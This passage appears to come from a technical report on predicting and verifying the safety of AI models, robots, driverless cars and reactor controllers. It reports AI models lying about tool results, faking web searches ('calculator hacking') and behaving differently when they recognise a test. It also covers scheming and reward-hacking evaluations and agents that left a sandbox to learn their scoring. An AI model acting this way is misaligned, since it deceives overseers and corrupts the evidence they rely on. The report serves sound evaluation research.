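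### Forecasting how a new language model will behave

OpenAI has compared sandbox forecasts for chat models with what happened after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take real conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a user message and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about what a tool returned. The researchers use the share of replies with each kind as their forecast, then run the same checks on real conversations after release to see how accurate it was. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4.

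The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. The researchers compared it with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which had led earlier models to misbehave. These prompts cover nine of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, so three new releases gave 27 comparisons. In 13 of them, the real rate of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13, and the challenging prompts did so in seven. Across all 27, the simulation was right in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16.

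The simulation was less reliable at predicting the rates themselves. The median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), but some errors were far larger. The largest for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate had been 11.0, so the simulation predicted a sharp fall, but the rate tripled.

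To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. Because the model and conversations were the same as in real use, any remaining difference came from the simulated environment. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was the software that generated the replies, which differed from the software in the released product. They have since changed it.

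The same method would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it. The simulation could therefore expose a new failure but, two releases later, give a badly wrong estimate of how common it was. By contrast, the robot simulators that ranked controllers well didn't need to reproduce any particular failure to do so.

Overall, the simulation also did no better than a simple forecast that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did better on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better. It came closer on eight of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and on only three of the nine whose rates changed less. Nobody knows before a release which rates will change, so a developer can't choose the better forecast for each. The researchers revised the GPT-5.4 forecasts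 after the model's release, though before looking at the results.

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's private conversations, so the study repeated the test with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The forecasts still picked the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Old conversations are good enough for a rough comparison, but people now ask models to do different things.

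### A language model in place of the tools

A chat reply depends little on outside systems, but an agent may make hundreds of *tool calls*, such as opening a file or sending a request to a server. Each result depends on the state of systems that have changed since the session. Testers often can't reconstruct the original state, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm they want to predict.

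Some sandboxes use a second language model to write what each tool would have returned. An agent that tries to delete a file gets a plausible confirmation, but no file is deleted. ToolEmu, from *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (2024), was an early example. Describing a new tool to a language model is much quicker than building a working copy, but the simulated results may be wrong. For example, the model could report that a test passed when the real program would have crashed.

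Williams and colleagues gave their tool simulator more information, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. It had access to the original session, so it could repeat a recorded result when the agent made the same call. It had a copy of the code as it stood at the time and could run many commands on it. It could also look up similar calls from other sessions and read, but not change, information on live services.

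In a test of realism, GPT-5.4 saw the start of a session and two continuations, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

That is a large improvement in plausibility, but a convincing result can still be false. A made-up error message may look just like a real one and still lead the agent to act differently. A better check is whether the agent behaves the same way with simulated tools as with real ones. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own sessions with simulated tools, its rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones, "just about, within error bars" according to OpenAI. This is encouraging for models similar to the one in the recordings. The original session helps less when a new model takes a very different path, which is when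 testers most need to know what would happen.

### When a system can tell that it is in a test

A realistic environment can still give a misleading result if the model recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*, and behaves differently. The model could look safer than it is if it behaves well only while it expects someone to be checking. It could also look less safe than it is if it treats a staged crime as a game.

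Williams and colleagues measured three signs of test awareness in GPT-5.2. A separate copy of the model classified each complete record as a test or real use. Monitors searched the original model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for any reasoning about how someone might oversee or grade it. Tests for *scheming* check whether a model secretly works against its developers' wishes, and tests for *reward hacking* check whether it gets a high score without doing the intended task.

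| Source of the records | Identified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight or grading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

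The first column of percentages shows only that the records contain enough clues to identify a test. Many clues were obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file named "solution.py". A model can be able to spot a test without thinking about it while working. GPT-5.2 could identify nearly all the mathematics tests when prompted, but its reasoning on them rarely mentioned oversight or grading.

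The averages also combine tests with very different results. About 6,000 of the 10,000 scheming runs came from one test about sabotaging a safety evaluation, and the model mentioned being in a test in 43.68% of those. It never did so in several of the other scheming tests. Rewriting a few conspicuous tests might therefore lower the average considerably without making the rest any harder to recognise.

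It is less certain whether awareness changed what the model did. A monitor read the reasoning and actions and rated, from 0 to 100, how much thoughts about oversight or grading had affected the model's decisions. The ratings averaged 50.5 for the scheming tests, 72.7 for the reward-hacking tests and 0.08 for real use. They suggest a substantial effect, but they are one model's interpretation of another's explanations. Testing for the effect directly would require giving the model the same task with and without the clues and comparing its actions. Written reasoning can also leave out what influenced a decision, so a low rating doesn't rule out an effect.

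Deployment simulation largely avoids the problem because it uses real conversations, and the table shows that its records look about as natural as those from real use. But ordinary conversations seldom give a model the chance to sabotage a safety evaluation. Testers have to stage such a situation to see what the model would do, and staging it reintroduces clues that the model is being tested.

### When a test affects the outside world

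In August 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that agents in an OpenAI evaluation had acted outside it, apparently to learn how the scoring worked. A sandbox run can therefore have real effects, even when everyone involved regards it as a test. Sandbox designers have to treat the system they are testing as a possible attacker.

Singh and colleagues distinguish a breach of containment, in which harm spreads outside the sandbox, from corruption of the evidence, in which the test gives a false result. An agent that leaves a sandbox to learn how it is scored could cause both. It may damage systems that belong to someone else, and if it uses what it learns, its later scores will partly measure its knowledge of the test.

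Connecting a sandbox to a live service or a real motor makes it more realistic but harder to contain, because errors can then have effects outside it. A late command that would spoil some data in a pure simulation can swing a metal arm once the hardware is connected. Read-only access, as in OpenAI's tool simulation, reduces the risk, though a request to read a web page can still carry private data in its URL.

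Safety devices may also share a weakness with the system they guard. If a robot's software stop signal waits in the same blocked queue as its other commands, the arm will keep moving. Singh and colleagues therefore want proof that each control was active and worked during the run. A wiring diagram shows only that an emergency stop was planned, so the record should include what triggered the stop, how long the relay took and where the arm came to rest under load.

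### The weakest necessary evidence

Singh and colleagues write their rule that a claim about real use is no stronger than its weakest necessary evidence as

L(D) = min e(d) over all d in Rel(D)

D is a claim about real use. Rel(D) lists the things the claim depends on, such as accurate timing or reliable containment. The failure of any one of them would defeat the claim. Each item d in the list has a grade e(d) of absent, weak, moderate or strong, and L(D) is the highest grade the claim can get. The table summarises four worked examples for hypothetical test set-ups.

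| Test result | Claim about real use | What limits it | Highest grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A driving system does well in a simulator | It is safe in city traffic | Hardware timing, comparison with real roads | Weak |
| A detector catches attacks on a test water plant | It will protect a different plant | Likeness of the attacks and of the plant | Weak |
| An agent completes tasks with sandboxed tools | It is safe with real accounts | Proof that permissions would contain it | Absent |
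| A robot arm does well in simulation and in paired comparisons with real tasks | It is safe to work beside people | Contact forces, timing, hidden triggers | Weak |

In each case, a narrower claim may have strong support, for example that the driving system handled the recorded simulated drives. The rule also shows what to measure next. The first grade would stay "weak" even with ten times as many simulated drives, but testing the car's real computers under load could remove one of the two limits on that grade.

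For the reactor, an operator might have strong evidence about the cooling, moderate evidence about the temperature sensor and none about how quickly the feed valve responds. The claim that the 55% plan will bring the temperature back within 30 minutes then gets the grade "absent". Timing the real valve would change this grade, but running another hundred simulations with a perfect valve would not.

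The rule is arguably too strict. A claim with nine strong supports and one weak one gets the same grade as a claim with ten weak ones, although most people would rather rely on the first. The grade also doesn't reflect the alternatives. While the reactor heats up, the operator has to choose between the 55% plan and shutting off the feed, and good evidence about which is better may be enough, even if neither option has strong evidence for every assumption.

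SureSim uses real trials to measure its simulator's error, so its conclusion about average success doesn't assume that the simulator is accurate and can be sound even if the simulator is badly wrong. An automatic shut-off can also reduce the number of assumptions that a sandbox result depends on, provided that it doesn't rely on the same sensors as the plan.

Much of the dispute is therefore about what belongs on the list. Singh and colleagues forbid removing an item just because its grade is inconvenient, but where no standard settles whether an item belongs, they leave the decision to a written judgement. A developer who wants a higher grade has a reason to argue for a shorter list, so someone else should check the list.

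The rule is too lenient in another respect. If a claim needs four independent assumptions, each with a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four hold is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, well below the chance for any one of them. Singh and colleagues accept that strong grades on every item don't prove a claim, and they present the lowest grade as a ceiling, not as a probability that the system is safe.

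## How small a failure rate testing can show

Tests could miss a rare failure even in a sandbox that matched reality perfectly. The 55% reactor plan fails in about 2% of the combinations of cooling and valve delay in its operating range. An engineer who tried 30 randomly chosen combinations would have a 55% chance of seeing no failure, since 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails in a share p of its runs. The chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get an upper limit on p, the tester finds the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

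(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After n runs without a failure, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes exactly 299 runs if none fail. If one fails, the tester can still meet that target but needs over 50% more runs in total.

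| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed with no failure | Runs needed with one failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

A few successes are weak evidence of a low failure rate. Perseverance's two successful drives on Claude's routes show only that the failure rate is below 78%. A language-model agent that completes the same office task in 20 out of 20 attempts could still fail at it 13% of the time.

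"95% confidence" means that a system with a failure rate at or above the limit would have at most a 5% chance of such a clean record. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below the limit. If a team tests mostly bad systems, many of those with clean records may still be bad, just as a validator's passes are less reliable when most proposals are bad.

### What breaks the calculation

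The formula assumes that the runs are independent, that the system doesn't change, and that each condition comes up as often in testing as it will in use.

Runs are not independent if they share whatever decides the outcome. Suppose a household robot does 300 clean runs, ten in each of 30 kitchens, and whether it fails depends entirely on the kitchen. The tester then has 30 trials instead of 300, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 9.5% rather than 1%. If a simulator has no randomness, running one plan from the same starting state 299 times counts as a single trial.

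After a repair or an update, the count of clean runs starts again from zero, because the earlier runs tested the old version. In late 2025, the robotaxi company Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. According to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, most of the incidents came after the repair, so the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, later opened an investigation into whether the new software had fixed the problem.

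Testing many versions makes it more likely that one will pass by chance. If a developer tests twenty versions that each fail 1% of the time, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them completes 299 runs without a failure. Someone who sees only that version's record will underestimate its failure rate.

The third assumption fails whenever use includes conditions that the test left out or made too rare. A robot's 299 clean runs in daylight don't show how often it would fail at night. Testers also have to notice every failure, and they may record a success when a robot cracks a plate without dropping it.

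### Ten billion hours for aircraft software

Some systems need failure rates far below 1%. For software that people's lives depend on, such as an aircraft's flight controls, a traditional target is a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for this. Software that just met the target would run for an average of ten billion hours before its first failure.

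| Copies running at once | Expected time to the first failure |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Even these times are too short for a firm conclusion, because a single failure gives only a rough estimate of the rate. By the 3/n rule, 95% confidence would require about thirty billion hours without a failure.

Butler and Finelli considered several ways around the problem, including running the tests faster than real time. If a program receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected time falls to 1.3 years. But a flight-control program receives ten or more inputs a second and usually needs most of its computer's capacity to keep up, so it can't run much faster. Someone also has to check whether each output is correct, which can take longer than producing it.

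Testers could also extrapolate from the failure rates of earlier versions. In one experiment, programmers removed six bugs from a program, and its failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08%. If that trend continued, the program would reach the aircraft target after programmers had removed 23 bugs. The last of these would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years of testing. Confirming that the trend continues that far would require the testing that the extrapolation was meant to avoid.

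A third idea is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and use the output that most versions agree on. If two versions each failed once in 100,000 hours and their failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. Butler and Finelli object that no feasible experiment can establish independence at such low rates, and that experiments with separately written programs are evidence against it. Failures in two simulators from different developers can also be correlated, as the smart-home tests showed.

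### How many miles for a driverless car

The target for cars is less demanding but still hard to test. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to American roads, where there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years.

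That is the best case, with no deaths. To estimate a fatality rate of that size to within 20%, the cars would have to be involved in about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Safer cars need longer tests because deaths occur less often. Injuries are much easier to study. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about four million miles without a reported injury would be enough for the first kind of claim.

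Kalra and Paddock concluded that nobody could demonstrate safety by test-driving before release. They were right about the timing. Self-driving fleets have since driven hundreds of millions of miles, but mostly with paying passengers, so this evidence was not available when companies decided to release the cars.

### What driverless fleets have shown by 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in and around Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas, and reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, roughly 3 where average drivers would have had 58. That gap is too large to be due to chance. Even if Waymo's true average were 8 such crashes over this distance, a count of 3 or fewer would occur only about 4% of the time.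 Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury.

Waymo makes this comparison itself, but from crash reports it must file with NHTSA, and it publishes the data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an independent research group, separately analyzed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the sort people report to the police and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

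Waymo's cars have not yet driven far enough to settle the question about deaths. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance. Zero deaths would therefore just miss the 95% standard, and a single death would raise the distance required to about 435 million miles. The national rate also isn't quite the right comparison for city streets. Waymo considers its mileage too low for a statistical conclusion about deaths and does not report them separately.

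When events are this rare, the result can depend on which ones count. In August 2026, a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and he then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police cited in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo's comparison includes crashes regardless of fault, so a similar death within its area and period would count against the cars, although most people wouldn't call it a failure of the driving software.

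The record also combines many versions of the software, so the average may not describe the version now on the road. Waymo points out that splitting the record by version would leave too few miles for each. If the whole fleet ran a new version and drove five million miles a week, that version would need more than a year to reach 275 million miles.

A good average also doesn't rule out failures in particular conditions. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars in 2026 because they might drive into standing water on faster roads, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). The recall followed an incident in San Antonio, which the published comparison doesn't cover. Waymo issued another recall after cars passed ramp-closure signs and entered freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway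 construction zones*. The comparison leaves out freeways, and none of its cities gets much snow.

Outsiders cannot calculate crash rates for other companies, because those companies have to report crashes but not mileage. IIHS found that only Waymo publishes its driverless miles.

Waymo's fleet record is strong evidence that its cars have injured fewer people per mile than human drivers on the streets where the cars drove. It is weak evidence about deaths, the newest software and unfamiliar roads, and no evidence about other companies' cars.

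### Looking for the most likely failure

Most of those miles were uneventful, and a tester with a simulator can skip many of them. Falsification does this by searching for the worst violation, however unlikely, while *adaptive stress testing* searches for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure.

The method treats the surroundings as an opponent whose moves are disturbances, such as gusts of wind or another pilot's turns. Each disturbance x has a probability p(x | s) in state s, taken from a model of the surroundings. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the opponent

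- log p(x | s) at every step,
- a fixed bonus if the run ends in a failure,
- a penalty equal to the miss distance if it doesn't.

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the opponent scores higher when it causes a failure through a more probable sequence of events. Three gusts that each have a one-in-ten chance have a joint probability of 0.001 and lower its score by 6.9 points. A single one-in-a-million gust lowers it by 13.8. The penalty for a miss guides the opponent toward failures before it has found any.

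Lee and colleagues used the method on ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and instructs them to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing it and supplied a prototype as a compiled program, so the researchers could not access its internal state. Instead, they chose only the seeds for the simulator's random-number generator. The same seeds always reproduce the same flight, so a tree search could return to an earlier moment and try different seeds from there.

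They searched 100 encounters between two aircraft and found a near mid-air collision in 18. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the pilot took to react to the first instruction. The pilot who had been told to climb therefore began climbing from below the other aircraft, and a reversal came too late. In some others, a pilot first flew opposite to the instruction, which pilots don't normally do.

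The search chose the pilots' manoeuvres to cause near collisions, so the 18% is not a failure rate. In nearly six million encounters drawn at random, a later prototype of ACAS X had a near collision about once in 5,700, compared with once in 4,600 for TCAS, the system it was to replace. The other 82 searches found no near collision, but they did not show that those encounters were safe. A near collision might have been impossible from that starting position, or the search might have missed it.

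A variant runs the new and old systems in parallel simulators with the same seeds and rewards failures that occur only in the new system. Developers can use this to check whether an update has introduced a weakness, which an overall failure rate may not reveal if the update also fixed something else.

### Testing dangerous conditions more often

To estimate a failure rate from directed tests, the tester has to correct for having picked dangerous conditions. *Importance sampling* does this with weights. Suppose that condition x has probability p(x) in use and q(x) in the test, and that C is 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. The estimate is

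p̂ = (1/n) Σ (p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)) · Cᵢ

A failure under a condition that the test made 500 times too common counts for only 1/500.

For the reactor, imagine that the feed valve is slow in one fault out of 1,000, and that a plan fails in half of those cases and never otherwise. Its true failure rate is 0.0005. With 1,000 ordinary runs, there is a 61% chance of seeing no failure. Now suppose that the tester makes the valve slow in half of the runs. Each of those has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. About 250 of the 1,000 runs will fail, and the estimate is

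250 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0005

These 1,000 runs give an estimate as precise as about 666,000 ordinary ones would.

The saving depends on knowing where the failures are. Suppose the plan also fails in one out of 1,000 cases with a normal valve, for a reason nobody has thought of. The true failure rate is then about 0.0015. Only 500 of the test runs have a normal valve, so there is again a 61% chance that none of them fails. The tester would then report about 0.0005, a third of the true rate, and the estimate would look very precise. If one of those runs failed, it would have a weight of almost 2 and would raise the estimate to about 0.0025.

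These errors average out over many repetitions of the test, so statisticians call the estimate unbiased, but someone who runs the test once can still get a wrong estimate. If the tester never uses a normal valve, the errors don't average out, because no number of runs could reveal the second kind of failure.

### A humanoid that seldom falls

Testers may not know which conditions are dangerous, and a good controller fails too rarely for them to find out by watching it. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, solved this by learning from earlier, worse versions of the same controller. Their controllers had to keep a simulated humanoid on its feet from a random standing pose. The median of five trained controllers let it fall once in 110,000 attempts. Training had taken about 300,000 attempts, so a test as long as the training could still have missed every failure.

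The weaker versions had fallen often during training, and the researchers trained a neural network on those falls to predict how risky each starting pose was. To find a failure, the program drew many random poses, tried the one with the highest predicted risk and repeated this until the humanoid fell. This took a median of 33 attempts, about 3,100 times fewer than random testing. Random testing took 77 hours on average, while the directed search took 6 minutes plus 70 minutes to train the network. With a simulated racing car, the search needed 5 attempts instead of 1,000.

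A much simpler method was to retry the poses that had caused falls during training. This often beat random testing, but it found no failures for one of the five humanoid controllers. That controller had learned to handle those poses but still fell from others, much as KataGo still lost to new variants of the ring.

Estimating the failure rate was harder than finding one failure. Importance sampling needed 15,000 attempts to get within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time, compared with 510,000 for random testing. That is a 34-fold reduction, whereas the reduction for finding one failure was 3,100-fold. Estimation is harder because it has to include every common way of falling, in the right proportions, while a search can stop at the first failure.

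For that reason, the best test does not simply choose poses in proportion to their risk. If f(x) is the chance of a fall from pose x, Uesato and colleagues show that the most precise estimate comes from

q(x) ∝ p(x) √f(x)

If one pose has a hundredth of the risk of another, it is therefore tested only a tenth as often, relative to how common each is in use.

The method assumes that the weak versions failed in ways related to how the final version fails. If training removed every old kind of fall and introduced a new one, the predictor would direct the test to the wrong poses, and a limited test would often underestimate the failure rate. The humanoid experiment reduces this danger because a predictor trained on weak controllers tends to overestimate risk, and the one used here also assigned more risk to poses unlike those in its training data. Uesato and colleagues also suggest running the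 random test alongside the directed one and trusting the random result if it finds several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but it does not help with a new kind of failure that is too rare for the random test to find.

The savings can still change decisions. The researchers compared 50 versions of the humanoid controller from different stages of training. By the end of random testing, 36 of them had never fallen, so the results gave no basis for choosing among those 36. Choosing by the directed estimates gave a version that fell less than a third as often as one picked at random from the 36.

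### A new plan has no record

All of these methods need a system that stays the same from one run to the next. A controller stays the same at least until its next update. A newly generated plan has no record of its own because it has never run before, and it may run only once.

If each simulation of a reactor plan takes a second, a tester can run the plan under 299 random conditions in five minutes. If nothing fails, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the plan's failure rate is below 1%. Five minutes is too long when fouling is reducing the reactor's cooling capacity by 6 kW a minute, though the tester could save time by using many computers at once. The limit also applies only to the simulated plant. SureSim corrects for a simulator's errors by pairing simulated trials with real ones, but a plan that will be carried out only once can't have 60 real trials first.

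The alternative is to rely on the generator's record. Suppose operators have carried out 299 of its plans, each for a different fault, and none has failed. The formula then gives an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate of plans from the whole process, including the validator that rejected other plans. This limit applies to the average over the kinds of faults the process has met, so it covers the next plan only if the next fault is effectively another random draw from the same collection.

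An average failure rate can hide much higher rates for some faults. Suppose nine out of ten faults are easy and an accepted plan has a 0.1% chance of failing on them, while the tenth is hard and the chance is 9%. The average is 0.99%, which is within the limit. But an operator who can see that today's fault is a hard one faces a 9% risk, and the long clean record offers little reassurance.

A good record can lead people to use a system for tasks the record doesn't cover, because they tend to hand over easy tasks first and harder ones once they trust it. The reactor's operators might start with cooling faults and, after 299 successes, ask for a plan to deal with contaminated feed. If the generator has never handled such a fault, the record may show that it writes valid commands and respects the listed limits, but it is almost no evidence that the generator can account for what the contaminant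 does to the reaction.

The generator's record and tests of the plan itself work best together. The record suggests what share of the generator's proposals are good, and the reliability of a passed test depends on that share. For an unfamiliar task, nobody knows the share, so tests of the plan have to provide most of the evidence. Much the same is true after the generator is updated, because the old record is for a different system.

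### When an opponent picks the conditions

A failure rate, like a benchmark's average score, depends on how often each condition occurs. People can at least try to measure how often certain weather or a worn valve occurs, but an opponent chooses the conditions, so there is no fixed set of frequencies to average over.

The same humanoid controller had a failure rate of one in 110,000 with random starting poses and about one in 33 when the search program picked them. Uesato and colleagues also show that an opponent with perfect knowledge would find the condition with the highest chance of failure and use it every time. The failure rate would then equal that chance, even if the condition would otherwise occur once in a million years.

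Real opponents are more dangerous than random bad luck but less dangerous than an attacker with perfect knowledge, and how dangerous they are depends on what they can observe and how many attempts they get. If each attempt on an agent has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and can then reuse whatever worked. Testing an agent against 299 fixed attacks without a failure limits its estimated failure rate only for attacks drawn from the same collection, and an attacker who has seen the defence has no reason to draw from that collection.

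A tester can still measure how often a system fails against a particular attacker, and should report the result with that attacker's knowledge, computing power and number of attempts. These figures are useful for comparing defences, but they are not upper limits, because a better attacker may make the system fail much more often, as KataGo's developers found after each repair. An upper limit for every attacker would have to cover the worst condition, and random sampling can easily miss a condition that is one in a billion.

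## Proofs and safeguards during execution

A proof covers every condition in a range at once, so it can cover a one-in-a-billion condition that random sampling would miss. In the linear model, for example, each kilowatt of lost cooling reduces the 55% reactor plan's 5 kW margin by exactly one kilowatt, so one run is enough to show that the margin stays positive at every cooling level above 55 kW.

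The same reasoning works whenever someone knows how fast the margin can shrink. If a run has a robustness value of ρ, and ρ changes by at most L per unit of change in the starting state, then every starting state within a distance of ρ/L also passes. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that covers a whole region in this way by running many closely spaced starting states and estimating L. The method's weakness is that the estimate will be too low if a learned controller reacts sharply to some small change that none of the runs included.

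Stronger methods calculate their bounds from the controller's own formula, so they don't depend on which states someone happened to run.

### Enclosing every state the system can reach

*Reachability analysis* computes a set that contains every state the system could get into. For the reactor, suppose that 1,200 kJ of surplus heat warms the contents by 1 °C. The temperature T then changes at

dT/dt = (heat − cooling)/20 °C per minute

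with heat and cooling in kilowatts. The sensor reads 80 °C, the limit is 90 °C, and the cooling valve stays fully open. The remaining uncertainty comes from the operating range: a sensor error of up to 2 °C, a feed valve that may take two minutes to move, 57 to 63 kW of cooling, and a final throughput of 52% to 58%.

The true temperature at the start is at most 82 °C. While the feed valve is stuck at full throughput, the temperature rises by at most (100 − 57)/20 = 2.15 °C a minute, which brings it to 86.3 °C at most. After that it rises by at most (58 − 57)/20 = 0.05 °C a minute, so half an hour after the fault it is no higher than 87.7 °C. No combination of values in those ranges can break the 90 °C limit in that time, even if the values keep changing during the run. The proof holds for only about 76 minutes, after which the upper bound passes 90 °C.

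With a learned controller, the heat depends on the output of a neural network, so a program has to bound that output for a range of inputs. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes one such program. It starts with a box of possible states and encloses each operation in the network between two straight lines. Combining the lines gives a box that bounds the next state, and the next step starts from that box. Lines give tighter bounds than plain ranges because they preserve the connections between quantities. If an error e lies between −1 and 1 and the controller subtracts exactly e, the next error is 0, but plain ranges would put it anywhere from −2 to 2.

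The boxes can still grow much faster than the true set of states. Suppose a square of states turns by 45 degrees at each step. The smallest upright box around the turned square has twice its area, so after ten steps the box is 1,024 times too large, although the square itself has not grown. Manganaris and colleagues report that this *wrapping effect* spoiled many early analyses of neural-network controllers. An oversized box still contains every reachable state, but it may overlap the unsafe set when no real path leads there, which leaves the analysis inconclusive. Later tools use better-fitting shapes, or split the box into smaller ones in which the straight lines fit more closely. Alpha-beta-CROWN can process tens of thousands of small boxes at once on a graphics processor.

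### A function that no motion can take below zero

A *barrier certificate* avoids following the system through time. It is a function h of the state x that meets three conditions:

- h(x) ≥ 0 at every permitted starting state,
- h(x) < 0 at every unsafe state,
- dh/dt ≥ −αh(x) wherever h(x) ≥ 0, for some fixed α > 0.

The last condition allows h to fall, but only more and more slowly as it approaches zero. It implies h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt), so h never drops below zero and the system never enters the unsafe set.

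For the reactor, let h = 90 − T and α = 0.1 per minute. A throughput of u% makes u kW of heat, and the worst permitted cooling is 57 kW, so dh/dt is −(u − 57)/20 at worst. The last condition then becomes

u ≤ 57 + 2(90 − T)

Under the rule, the reactor may run at up to 97% throughput at 70 °C, 77% at 80 °C, and 57% at 90 °C. It can briefly make more heat than the cooling can remove, as long as it slows down in time. A constant throughput of 55% satisfies the rule at every temperature up to the limit, so the reactor stays below 90 °C as long as it has at least 57 kW of cooling. A throughput of 58% breaks the rule above 89.5 °C.

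This certificate assumes that throughput changes instantly. If the valve is slow, a reactor at 89 °C and full throughput will overheat before the valve moves, even though it looks safe at h = 1. A valid certificate would have to depend on the valve as well as the temperature. When there are many variables, a suitable function is hard to guess, so researchers often train a neural network to serve as h. Failing to find a suitable function doesn't prove that the system is unsafe, since one they didn't try might have worked.

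### Propose, search for a violation, repeat

*Counterexample-guided synthesis* is a loop between a learner and a verifier. The learner trains a controller and a certificate to satisfy the conditions at a set of sample states. The verifier then searches the whole range for a state that violates them. Any such state is added to the training set, and the loop repeats until the verifier proves that no violations remain.

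Suppose the learner may choose only one fixed throughput for the reactor, with the certificate above and an initial training set of 70, 80 and 85 °C.

| Round | Learner's throughput | Violation that the verifier finds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | 89 °C |
| 2 | 59% | 89.5 °C |
| 3 | 58% | 90 °C |
| 4 | 57% | none exists |

Each of the first three controllers satisfied the rule at every temperature in its training set, yet each could eventually overheat a reactor with 57 kW of cooling. Only the last round gives a guarantee, because only that round produced a proof covering every temperature. The proof holds regardless of how the learner arrived at 57%. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes pairing an imprecise learner with a formal verifier as unintuitive, but reports that it works on many different problems.

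The loop may also never finish if the learner's network is too simple to represent any valid certificate or the verifier runs out of time. Alpha-beta-CROWN first searches for a violation, then tries to bound the whole range in one pass, and finally splits the range into smaller pieces until it succeeds or reaches a time limit. It returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". An "unknown" result gives no more assurance than a falsification search that found no violation.

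Li and colleagues add that the loop often needs a carefully prepared starting network and can produce a controller that is hard to verify. They recommend *certified training*, which adds the verifier's bounds to the training objective. In their example of a simulated drone moving in a vertical plane, certified training produced a controller that was five times faster to verify than one from the ordinary loop.

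### The controllers that verifiers can handle

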